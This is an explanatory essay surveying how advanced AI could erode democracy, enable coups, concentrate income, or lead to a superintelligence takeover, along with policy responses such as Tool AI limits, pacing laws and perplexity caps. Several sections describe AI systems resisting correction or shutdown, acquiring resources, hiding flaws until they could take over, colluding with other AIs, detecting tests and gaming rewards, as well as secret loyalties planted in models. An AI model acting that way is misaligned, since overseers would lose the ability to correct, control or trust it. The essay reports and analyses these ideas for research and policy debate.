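The best reply is that jobs consist of many tasks, which is why AI that reads scans has not replaced radiologists. Caretakers might earn more, because work that machines can't do becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. But higher pay wouldn't fully answer Myerson, who is also concerned about who runs large organisations. If machines replace the officials in a ministry, those officials can no longer refuse unlawful orders, however well other workers are paid.

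Myerson wants to reinforce the local foundations of political institutions. This suits the problem he describes, since caretakers would still have local knowledge and responsibilities that a distant headquarters lacked. It could become less effective once robots can do caretakers' jobs, so towns would have to build up their influence before then. Myerson also suggests that if people don't want a society with less human intelligence, they might tax AI to subsidise education.

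### Seizing power on purpose

Everything described so far could happen through separate decisions that nobody intended as an attack on democracy. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar instead consider leaders who set out to take power. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. AI could remove this obstacle if systems that obeyed one person replaced soldiers, officials and engineers.

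Such loyalty could be open. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and the army might deploy them in a crisis before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal. The head of an AI company could also create a secret loyalty by telling obedient AI engineers to build it into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already trained models with an aim that stays hidden until a signal appears, but Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would still be very difficult to do this to a prominent system undetected.

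A third danger is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's. They could use it to hack the army's machines, design new weapons or plan a political takeover. The dangers reinforce one another, because people with the best AI could also hide loyalties that weaker systems would fail to detect.

Slow erosion and deliberate seizure require different AI abilities. Erosion requires AI that is good enough and cheaper than people across a large part of the economy and government. Myerson's version requires only AI that can do office work. For seizure, Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Their most distinctive scenarios also require robots that can fight without soldiers, but not a whole army of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.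 A coup could therefore come while most people still had jobs and growth was close to normal.

Better techniques for making AI follow instructions would help a coup leader as much as anyone else, unless developers also trained it to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules requiring AI to refuse such orders, along with independent checks for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI for a coup. They believe these measures could make the risk very low, but only if they are in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup.

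### Who receives the income when AI does the work

The arguments about slow erosion depend heavily on how far workers' share of income falls. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat output as coming from physical capital, such as machines, robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Neither physical capital nor thinking can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

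| What AI can do | Workers' share in the long run | AI services' share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people as a tool | Remains substantial | Falls towards zero | Remains substantial |
| Do some essential tasks alone | Recovers as people move to the other tasks | Rises, then falls towards zero | Remains substantial |
| Do every essential task alone | Falls towards zero | May soar, then falls towards zero | Rises towards everything |

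A simple case of their formula shows the difference between being poor and having little influence. Suppose physical capital and thinking each earn half of all income, people do all the thinking, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. AI that is interchangeable with people then multiplies the amount of thinking by ten. If physical capital stays the same, output rises by 82 percent, but human wages fall from 50 percent of total income to less than 1 percent. If physical capital also grows tenfold, so does output, and wages return to their old level. Workers can then buy as much as before, but they receive only 5 percent of total income.

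In the middle row of the table, essential human work keeps its value. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will lose their economic leverage before AI can do nearly everything. But wages recover only in the long run, and Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise first, perhaps for a long time. A government could become less democratic during that period, and higher wages later might not reverse the change.

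In the bottom row, the owners of robots and chips receive almost everything. American wealth is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and ownership of public company shares scores more than 0.9.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at physical capital would remain effective. A tax on AI services could help for a while, but it would eventually raise little because the researchers expect those services to earn a vanishing share of income. That prediction is less certain than the fall in wages, because it requires AI to become plentiful compared with the machines it runs on. If the two grew at the same rate, as the paper also assumes for the long run, AI's owners would keep a lasting share under the paper's formula.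 Workers would lose nearly all of their share in either case.

### Whether people could act in time

While governments still depended on voters, voters could tax the owners of capital and share out the income. Growiec and colleagues compare a basic income paid for by capital taxes with "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. People could not sell these shares, because ownership might otherwise become concentrated again. In theory, both policies can spread income equally well, but a basic income leaves the capital with its present owners, who could move it abroad or lobby for payments to grow more slowly than profits. Both policies would therefore work better if countries coordinated them.

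The two policies also differ in when people need political leverage. A government could cut a basic income in any budget, including those passed after it has stopped needing its citizens. Shares would be harder to take back, because most of the population would already own them. The researcher Saffron Huang has argued for such "pre-distribution" instead of payments after the damage, according to the moderator of a panel in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. If Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is right, voters would have decades to arrange share ownership. If growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, they would probably have to start before most of them had noticed any fall in their wages.

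Owners and politicians are also unlikely to act as one group. Companies compete, parties want to defeat one another, and a losing faction may offer the public something in return for support. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries to protect competition and freedom. Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to look beyond market shares to how much of the economy one person controls. In a simplified version of Carvalho's example, someone buys 51 percent of a $100 billion company for $51 billion. The company uses its own money to buy controlling stakes in ten firms worth $10 billion each, and each of those does the same with ten firms worth $1 billion. The buyer now controls companies worth $300 billion in total, perhaps without dominating any single market. Carvalho would also have some legislators chosen by lot and have other rich democracies build their own AI.

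Rivalry protects democracy much better against a coup than against slow erosion. Fierce competition gives companies and armies even more reason to replace people with AI. Rivals can resist a coup by watching one another and refusing to cooperate, but only while their AI is of similar quality. Forethought warns that if AI took over AI research, a company with a small lead might quickly get far ahead. Davidson and colleagues therefore want powerful people to agree on safeguards now, while none of them can be sure of winning.

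AI may also be unable to completely replace the people who run a state. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will always need some officials who could refuse an order. That protection would be weaker if a ruler needed only a few hundred loyal people instead of hundreds of thousands.

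Finally, AI could strengthen citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines people using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This takes time and expertise today but could become easy for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests at a speed people can't match, and Drago and Laine want AI that answers to each user.

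These tools would help most while voters could still remove a government and had AI nearly as good as the government's own. Page also describes a darker possibility, like the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. If the government got such AI first, it could identify anyone organising against it, and proof that a minister had lied would be of little use to people who could no longer vote the minister out.

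## The view that superintelligence is a separate and greater danger

A dictator who took power with obedient machines would still be human, and could die, relent or lose to a rival. Some writers worry more about a later stage, when no human would be in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They think it differs in kind from the AI that would drive a growth boom. If that AI puts people out of work or helps hackers shut down a power grid, people can see what went wrong and change course, but they probably can't if a superintelligence turns against them.

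Yudkowsky and Soares define the boundary by whether an AI would win a conflict with humanity, according to *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on LessWrong. "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. "After", it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try.

An AI that fell short of superintelligence could cross this boundary if people had already given it control of armies and power stations, so the boundary isn't a fixed level of intelligence.

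### Only one real attempt

Alignment means giving an AI aims that fit what people want. People have to align an AI before the boundary, but the alignment has to hold afterwards, and they can't be sure of surviving a test run after it. The book's online supplement imagines making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making Bob mock dictator of a small town first would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat Bob up, and Bob would know it. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether they would steal a billion.

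Yudkowsky's main comparison is with space probes, which engineers can't retrieve after launch. NASA lost the Mars Observer after an eleven-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

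Engineers can plan to correct mistakes after launch, but a mistake can disable the means of correcting it. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so it could receive no more updates. Similarly, developers might expect to correct a superintelligence after releasing it, but an error in the system could make it resist correction.

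Even a fairly competent team depends heavily on being able to try again. If each attempt at a hard problem has an independent 30 percent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

These comparisons don't show how likely alignment is to fail. Viking 1, after all, landed safely and worked for six years before the faulty update. Yudkowsky replies that NASA understood its probes far better than AI companies understand their models. He compares the companies to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but didn't know why they worked.

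### Why people might hand over control, or lose it

Growiec and Prettner give an economic reason to expect an AI takeover. Suppose one shipping company has managers approve every decision its AI makes, while a competitor lets its AI act within seconds. If the AI usually decides better than the managers, the first company must copy the second or lose its customers. Armies face even more pressure to let AI act without approval. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, told the US Senate that people may lose control by "gradually handing it over".

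Growiec and Prettner also point to slow human decisions, which they think would prevent a real boom unless AI took over. They expect that if managers, ministers and generals stay in charge, growth will rise but not explode, and the AI's own actions will pose no extinction risk.

This economic argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that superintelligence is a separate danger, because it applies to any AI that makes decisions faster and better than managers, which human-level AI might do. If the argument is right, the boom and the takeover would happen together. But people could take back the decisions they had delegated to an AI as long as it didn't resist, even if doing so was expensive. Growiec and Prettner therefore also need their technical argument to show that a takeover would be permanent.

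They expect training to produce capable, forward-looking systems that do whatever earns a reward, which may not be what their makers intended. Intelligence alone wouldn't correct this, because a very intelligent system could in principle pursue any goal. A system with almost any open-ended goal would also have reasons to acquire resources, keep running and stop people from changing the goal. For instance, a system that maximised the output of some product could make more of it with more electricity, but couldn't make any if someone switched it off. Such a system could compete with people for energy without being conscious or hostile.

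An AI that starts with good goals could still become dangerous if it kept those goals unchanged after people discovered a new harm, such as a pollutant whose effects took years to appear. Growiec and Prettner call an AI "corrigible" if its goals can adapt to such discoveries without being corrupted.

They combine these steps into a formula for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Let *p*₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its aims are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI with good aims is not corrigible. Then:

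*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The table shows some values that Growiec and Prettner chose to roughly match well-known people's overall estimates. Those people did not give the separate probabilities themselves.

| Whose overall estimate the values match | AI arrives | It takes over | Wrong aims at first | Not corrigible | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% |
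| Geoffrey Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

If every step has a 50 percent chance to begin with, halving the chance of a takeover halves the total risk, to about 9 percent. Halving the chance of the AI starting with wrong aims lowers the total only to 16 percent, because an AI that starts with good aims can still go wrong later. On these numbers, keeping people in charge helps much more than improving the AI's initial aims. But Growiec and Prettner think competition would make it hard to keep people in charge for long.

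### Government before and after control is lost

In the most extreme version of this view, the form of government hardly matters once people have lost control. Neither voters nor a dictator can stop an AI that no official can switch off. Soldiers might stop a coup by refusing to fire, but that wouldn't stop a superintelligence with its own robots and factories.

The form of government matters for longer if people hand over control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to disempowerment, as long as people can still replace the systems and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A democracy in which courts and voters regularly question such decisions might notice the danger sooner than a dictatorship whose officials are afraid to report bad news.

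Before anyone builds superintelligence, institutions decide whether to build it, who may do so and what would make them stop. Safeguards against a sudden loss of control therefore have to come early. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends halting development at an appropriate point, such as when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

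Governments' willingness to stop the race to superintelligence will depend on what they expect the winner to gain. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence can overpower all the others, and an "extinction doctrine", which holds that the AI escapes everyone's control. Followers of both agree that people could not control a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with their own, but they disagree about whether developers will learn to align it in time. A government has a strong reason to race if it expects to control its superintelligence, but nothing to gain from winning if it expects to lose control. Even a dictator would lose power in that case, so rival governments might find it easier to agree to stop if both expected to lose control than if either expected to rule the world.

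Bengio is concerned about both dangers. Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) warns of "rogue AIs" that would pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended the results. Amadori and colleagues quote Bengio's warning that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, which would contradict "the very principle of democracy". *AI and Catastrophic Risk* proposes an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. Sharing the research among several countries would avoid having to trust any single government or company with it, but would also give more people access to dangerous knowledge.

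Some AI company leaders now describe the danger in similar terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. On 22 November 2026, after the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Wang found it hard to imagine humans controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and added the next day that this path is "not inevitable", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported.

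These statements are evidence of what company leaders are willing to say in public, but not of when superintelligence will come or what it would do. Both companies have a commercial interest in public beliefs about AI's power and in how governments respond. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to step in, according to Common Dreams. Fithian thinks democratic governments, rather than AI companies, should set the agenda. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and saw the danger in the people who own the technology.

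### Whether intelligence is enough

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concludes that their thesis remains unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The second question is where people most often object that intelligence is not the same as power, since a brilliant prisoner may stay in prison for life.

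Sienicki and Sienicki develop this objection, arguing that to cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI would also need the freedom to act, access to physical or digital systems, and the ability to keep operating while people tried to stop it. Safeguards would have to fail as well. Brilliance at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI could exterminate a population spread across the world.

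Those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people will provide most of what a superintelligence lacks. Companies already want AI to run their computers, and competition will push them to give it factories, bank accounts and weapons. Amadori and colleagues add that a superintelligence could make itself indispensable to powerful people or persuade its developers to give it more freedom.

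This reply works best for an AI that arrives after a boom, when machines already run much of the economy. If a superintelligence appeared in a laboratory while robots were still scarce, it would have to persuade people to work for it, or build its own machines without anyone stopping it. Keeping AI away from weapons and essential services could therefore give people more time. However, these restrictions would also reduce the growth that made AI attractive, so companies and armies would be under constant pressure to relax them.

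### Whether gradual progress would give enough warning

Many AI researchers doubt that there is a sharp boundary. One alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion extends the story about Bob to many generations of Bobs, who would work first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as mayors of real towns. Disaster could come without warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects failures to become visible and grow over time, so even if people ignored them, they would have had many chances to respond.

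Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on progress being sudden. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that a chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size. Someone who saw only the brains could hardly tell where on the smooth path between them a species would become able to reach the moon. Yudkowsky also compares continuous progress to the German invasion of France in 1940. The French expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and more probably a week, which would leave time to move troops. Although German battalions crossed the border one after another, France couldn't rebuild its defences before it fell.

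More important, an AI's reasons for behaving well could change once it was able to take over. Suppose that ten generations of AI share a hidden flaw, and that a test of each generation has an independent 50 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that all ten tests miss the flaw is about one in a thousand. But if the flaw affects behaviour only when an AI thinks it could take over, all ten tests might miss it for the same reason, and passing all ten would be hardly better evidence of safety than passing one.

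The alignment researcher finds it implausible that an AI would lie in wait for a later generation to act, since it would have to care about very little else and identify with its successors. Another participant, who thinks the boundary matters, concedes that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of success might try to take over anyway because it expected later systems to replace it, which would at least warn people. *Preparing for a warning shot* similarly judges that the old assumption of no warning looks weaker now, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", and they expect any clear disaster to come from a much weaker AI.

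Continuity therefore makes it more likely that people will learn something useful in time, but there would still be a first time that an AI could win. The two sides disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems would carry over. One sceptic in the discussion notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky would say that moving to superintelligence is more like going from Earth to Mars. Neither comparison can settle this, and the answer may differ between safety methods.

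### Whether competing superintelligences would protect people

*A Dark Forest of ASIs* applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to superintelligences. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other. Several superintelligences might likewise deter one another from attacking if none could defeat all the others.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that such a balance would last. Software can be copied onto all available hardware, so a small advantage in intelligence could grow as the better system acquired more computers and improved itself, until it dominated. They think people would do badly even if the balance held.

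Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to make deals with one another. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a few children governing a city of sociopaths who are initially split into rival factions. The children reward anyone who reports a plot, but the sociopaths eventually realise that they can seize the treasure chest that holds the rewards. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal deal from the AIs' point of view. They would read each other's code, negotiate a share of the future for each, and adopt one set of goals that reflected the bargain. According to the post, it probably wouldn't work quite like this, because the AIs' values may not fit into an explicit formula and one AI could deceive another about which code it was running.

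Such obstacles might prevent a perfect agreement between AIs, but a rough one could be enough. Human states that distrust each other have often divided up a weaker country's territory. Deterrence protects those who can retaliate, and people might not be able to. The objection is much stronger if at least one powerful AI is on people's side, since it could expose the others or fight them. But this requires that someone has already aligned that AI and that it is roughly as capable as its rivals.

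### Whether an aligned superintelligence would remove other dangers

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might make them safer, for instance by designing vaccines against engineered viruses or helping rival states verify a treaty. Anyone who thinks existing dangers are large therefore has a reason to want one, and never building it could leave people more exposed to those dangers. This doesn't weaken the claim that superintelligence is a separate danger, because the benefit depends on avoiding that danger.

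Growiec and Prettner's best case, in which AI has the right aims and remains corrigible, has no extinction risk, but only because they leave out every danger that doesn't come from AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges created by rapid progress "but not all of them", because some would come too early for it to help and others would need action beforehand, such as an agreement to share power.

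It is also unclear what alignment would mean for an AI as far above people in intelligence as people are above ants. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this through imagined memoirs of humans whom ants had tried to align. In one, the arrangement kept humans from doing science. Conitzer suggests that many proposed alignment methods may be badly inadequate for superintelligence, or that their proponents have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. In the second case, the methods might still be good enough for the AI that would drive an economic boom.

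## The view that growth can be had while superintelligence is put off

If superintelligence is the greatest danger, people might stop short of it and still enjoy much of the wealth that weaker AI can produce. Some who hold this view would forbid superintelligence, at least until someone can show it is safe. Others would continue towards it, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. Both groups have to say which systems to hold back, what that would cost, and who could make every developer comply.

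### Which systems to forbid

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes to bar AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Each property causes little trouble on its own. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would allow them under careful management. For instance, a highly intelligent general system could answer scientists' questions without acting on its own.

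Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and would use caps on computing power, backed by security mechanisms in the chips, to keep developers from building more powerful systems. People would make the important decisions. If a tool acted by itself, its developers would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The most reliable justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend the method to much larger ones. But a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely, and it is much easier to specify that an off switch works than that a system will never persuade its operators not to use it.

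Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by putting off superintelligence. Some of the most capable AI is already narrow, such as systems that model scientific data or recognise speech, and it can speed up medicine by helping existing biologists and chemists. Curing every disease would take longer, which Aguirre accepts is a real loss. If some benefits require AGI, people could have them later, once they knew how to build it safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

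Tools could still help someone make chemical weapons, manipulate people individually, or displace many workers over several years. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, and some form of basic income or universal assets. But in the March 2025 essay, Aguirre judges tools to be "probably manageable" only while they remain comparable to the most advanced systems of that time. A strict reading of the rule might already forbid some of today's agents.

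### What it would cost to keep only tools

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", it can do their jobs at least as well as they can, and it can copy itself. Output *Y* in the two worlds is:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)

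Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*M*))^(1−α)

Here *K* is physical capital, α is the share of income it earns, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *M* is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. Firms get more agents by buying more computing equipment, whose price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. AI helps human researchers improve technology in both worlds, but it can replace them only in Agent World, so only Tool World runs short of people.

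Across simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6 points. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the simulations, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

Sytsma variously describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World's. None of these figures follows directly from the average growth gap. If Tool World grows by 2 percent a year and Agent World by 5.8 percent, the ratio of their economies after twenty years is (1.058/1.02)^20, or about 2.1. A ratio of 3.6 would require Agent World to grow about 6.7 percentage points faster every year.

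This is probably because a few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average ratio. Suppose the gap is 2.6 points in nine simulations out of ten and 14.6 points in the tenth. The average gap is then 3.8 points and the median 2.6, as in the study. Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large in the nine simulations but 14.5 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is 2.9. A few even faster simulations would bring it to 3.6, and Sytsma reports some in which Agent World is several orders of magnitude larger. The fourfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much output people would typically lose by choosing tools. At the median gap, people in Tool World would give up about 40 percent of the output they could have had in 2045, whereas a ratio of 3.6 implies 72 percent.

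Sytsma estimates this cost by assuming that alignment has been solved and that the change to an economy of agents goes smoothly, in order to find the most that people could gain. Choosing tools through 2045 would then be worthwhile if it brought safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. With American GDP of about $85,000 per person and the $10 million value of a life that Jones uses, that equals lowering everyone's risk of death by 1 to 2.4 percentage points. By this rough measure, a ban on agents would be worthwhile to anyone who puts the risk of extinction from autonomous AI at 5 percent and expects the ban to remove most of it.

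A bigger problem for people who want both safety and rapid growth is that growth in Tool World rises by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Agent World includes both human-level AI and superintelligence, so the study can't show how much growth would be lost by allowing the first and forbidding the second. It does suggest that stopping partway forgoes most of the gain. Growth improves only slightly where agents make up 10 to 50 percent of researchers, but where they make up more than 90 percent, Agent World is growing at least 15 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045.

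### How long it would be worth waiting

Aguirre's argument that the benefits can wait overlooks the people who will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If people have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult, then building it lengthens the average life unless the chance of extinction is above 97 percent.

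Some delay can still be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if nearly all the benefit comes from much longer lives, people alive today lose about 0.75 percent of it with each year of delay. At a 20 percent risk of extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. If safety research is going well, this could easily justify waiting several years, but it would be very hard to justify waiting forty. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly, while researchers have the actual system to study, before deploying anything stronger.

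A planner who also cares about future generations would wait much longer, because those generations would lose little from a delay and everything from extinction. Many people therefore disagree about how long to wait because they disagree about whose interests count.

The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and proposes leaving some of the resulting problems to an aligned superintelligence. There is little point in working out detailed rules now for machines that nobody has invented if far better advice will be available by the time anyone builds them. But people can't wait that long to prevent a coup that uses weaker AI or an attack with a new weapon. They also can't wait to agree to share power or the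 resources of space, because countries might sign such an agreement while each thinks it could lose, but the eventual winner would have little reason to.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI's benefits soon but thinks AI is now improving too quickly for safety work to keep pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth, and called on companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would make them slow down. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

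Under the proposed law, the leading companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, since a model can be dangerous before its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors do. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account of the essay, Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for them.

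The plan is most specific about AI that helps build its own successors. AI companies have long used their models for small jobs of this kind, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds the next one without people understanding how. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, but could use it for safety work immediately. The agency could lengthen the wait.

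Such waits add up over several generations of models, but the total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep working with the older model during each one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even a strict version of the rule would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hopes for in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

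Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and repeated that the driver should stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei expects evaluators and better tests to show this in time, so he and Häggström disagree largely about how well anyone can measure danger.

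### A limit measured by perplexity

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still favour building smarter AI. People might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer follow what it was doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits would rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman would therefore postpone the more extreme kinds of superintelligence, possibly for a long time, without ruling them out.

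They would measure a model's ability partly by its perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, or token, that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so better predictions lower it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have an average loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

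GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The measure is attractive because it has kept falling in step with real progress, while many benchmarks have become too easy to be useful.

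Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He values loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make the model far more capable without changing the measured loss. The table gives OpenAI's figures alongside Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many capability tests, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply.

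| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning tasks have flaws, a model may learn to raise its score in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, the company's models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A limit on loss might therefore lead companies to reach the same ability by a more dangerous method. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests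 of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but some independent critics share these concerns. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think further training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the limit because it would slow one important source of progress and companies could add other limits later.

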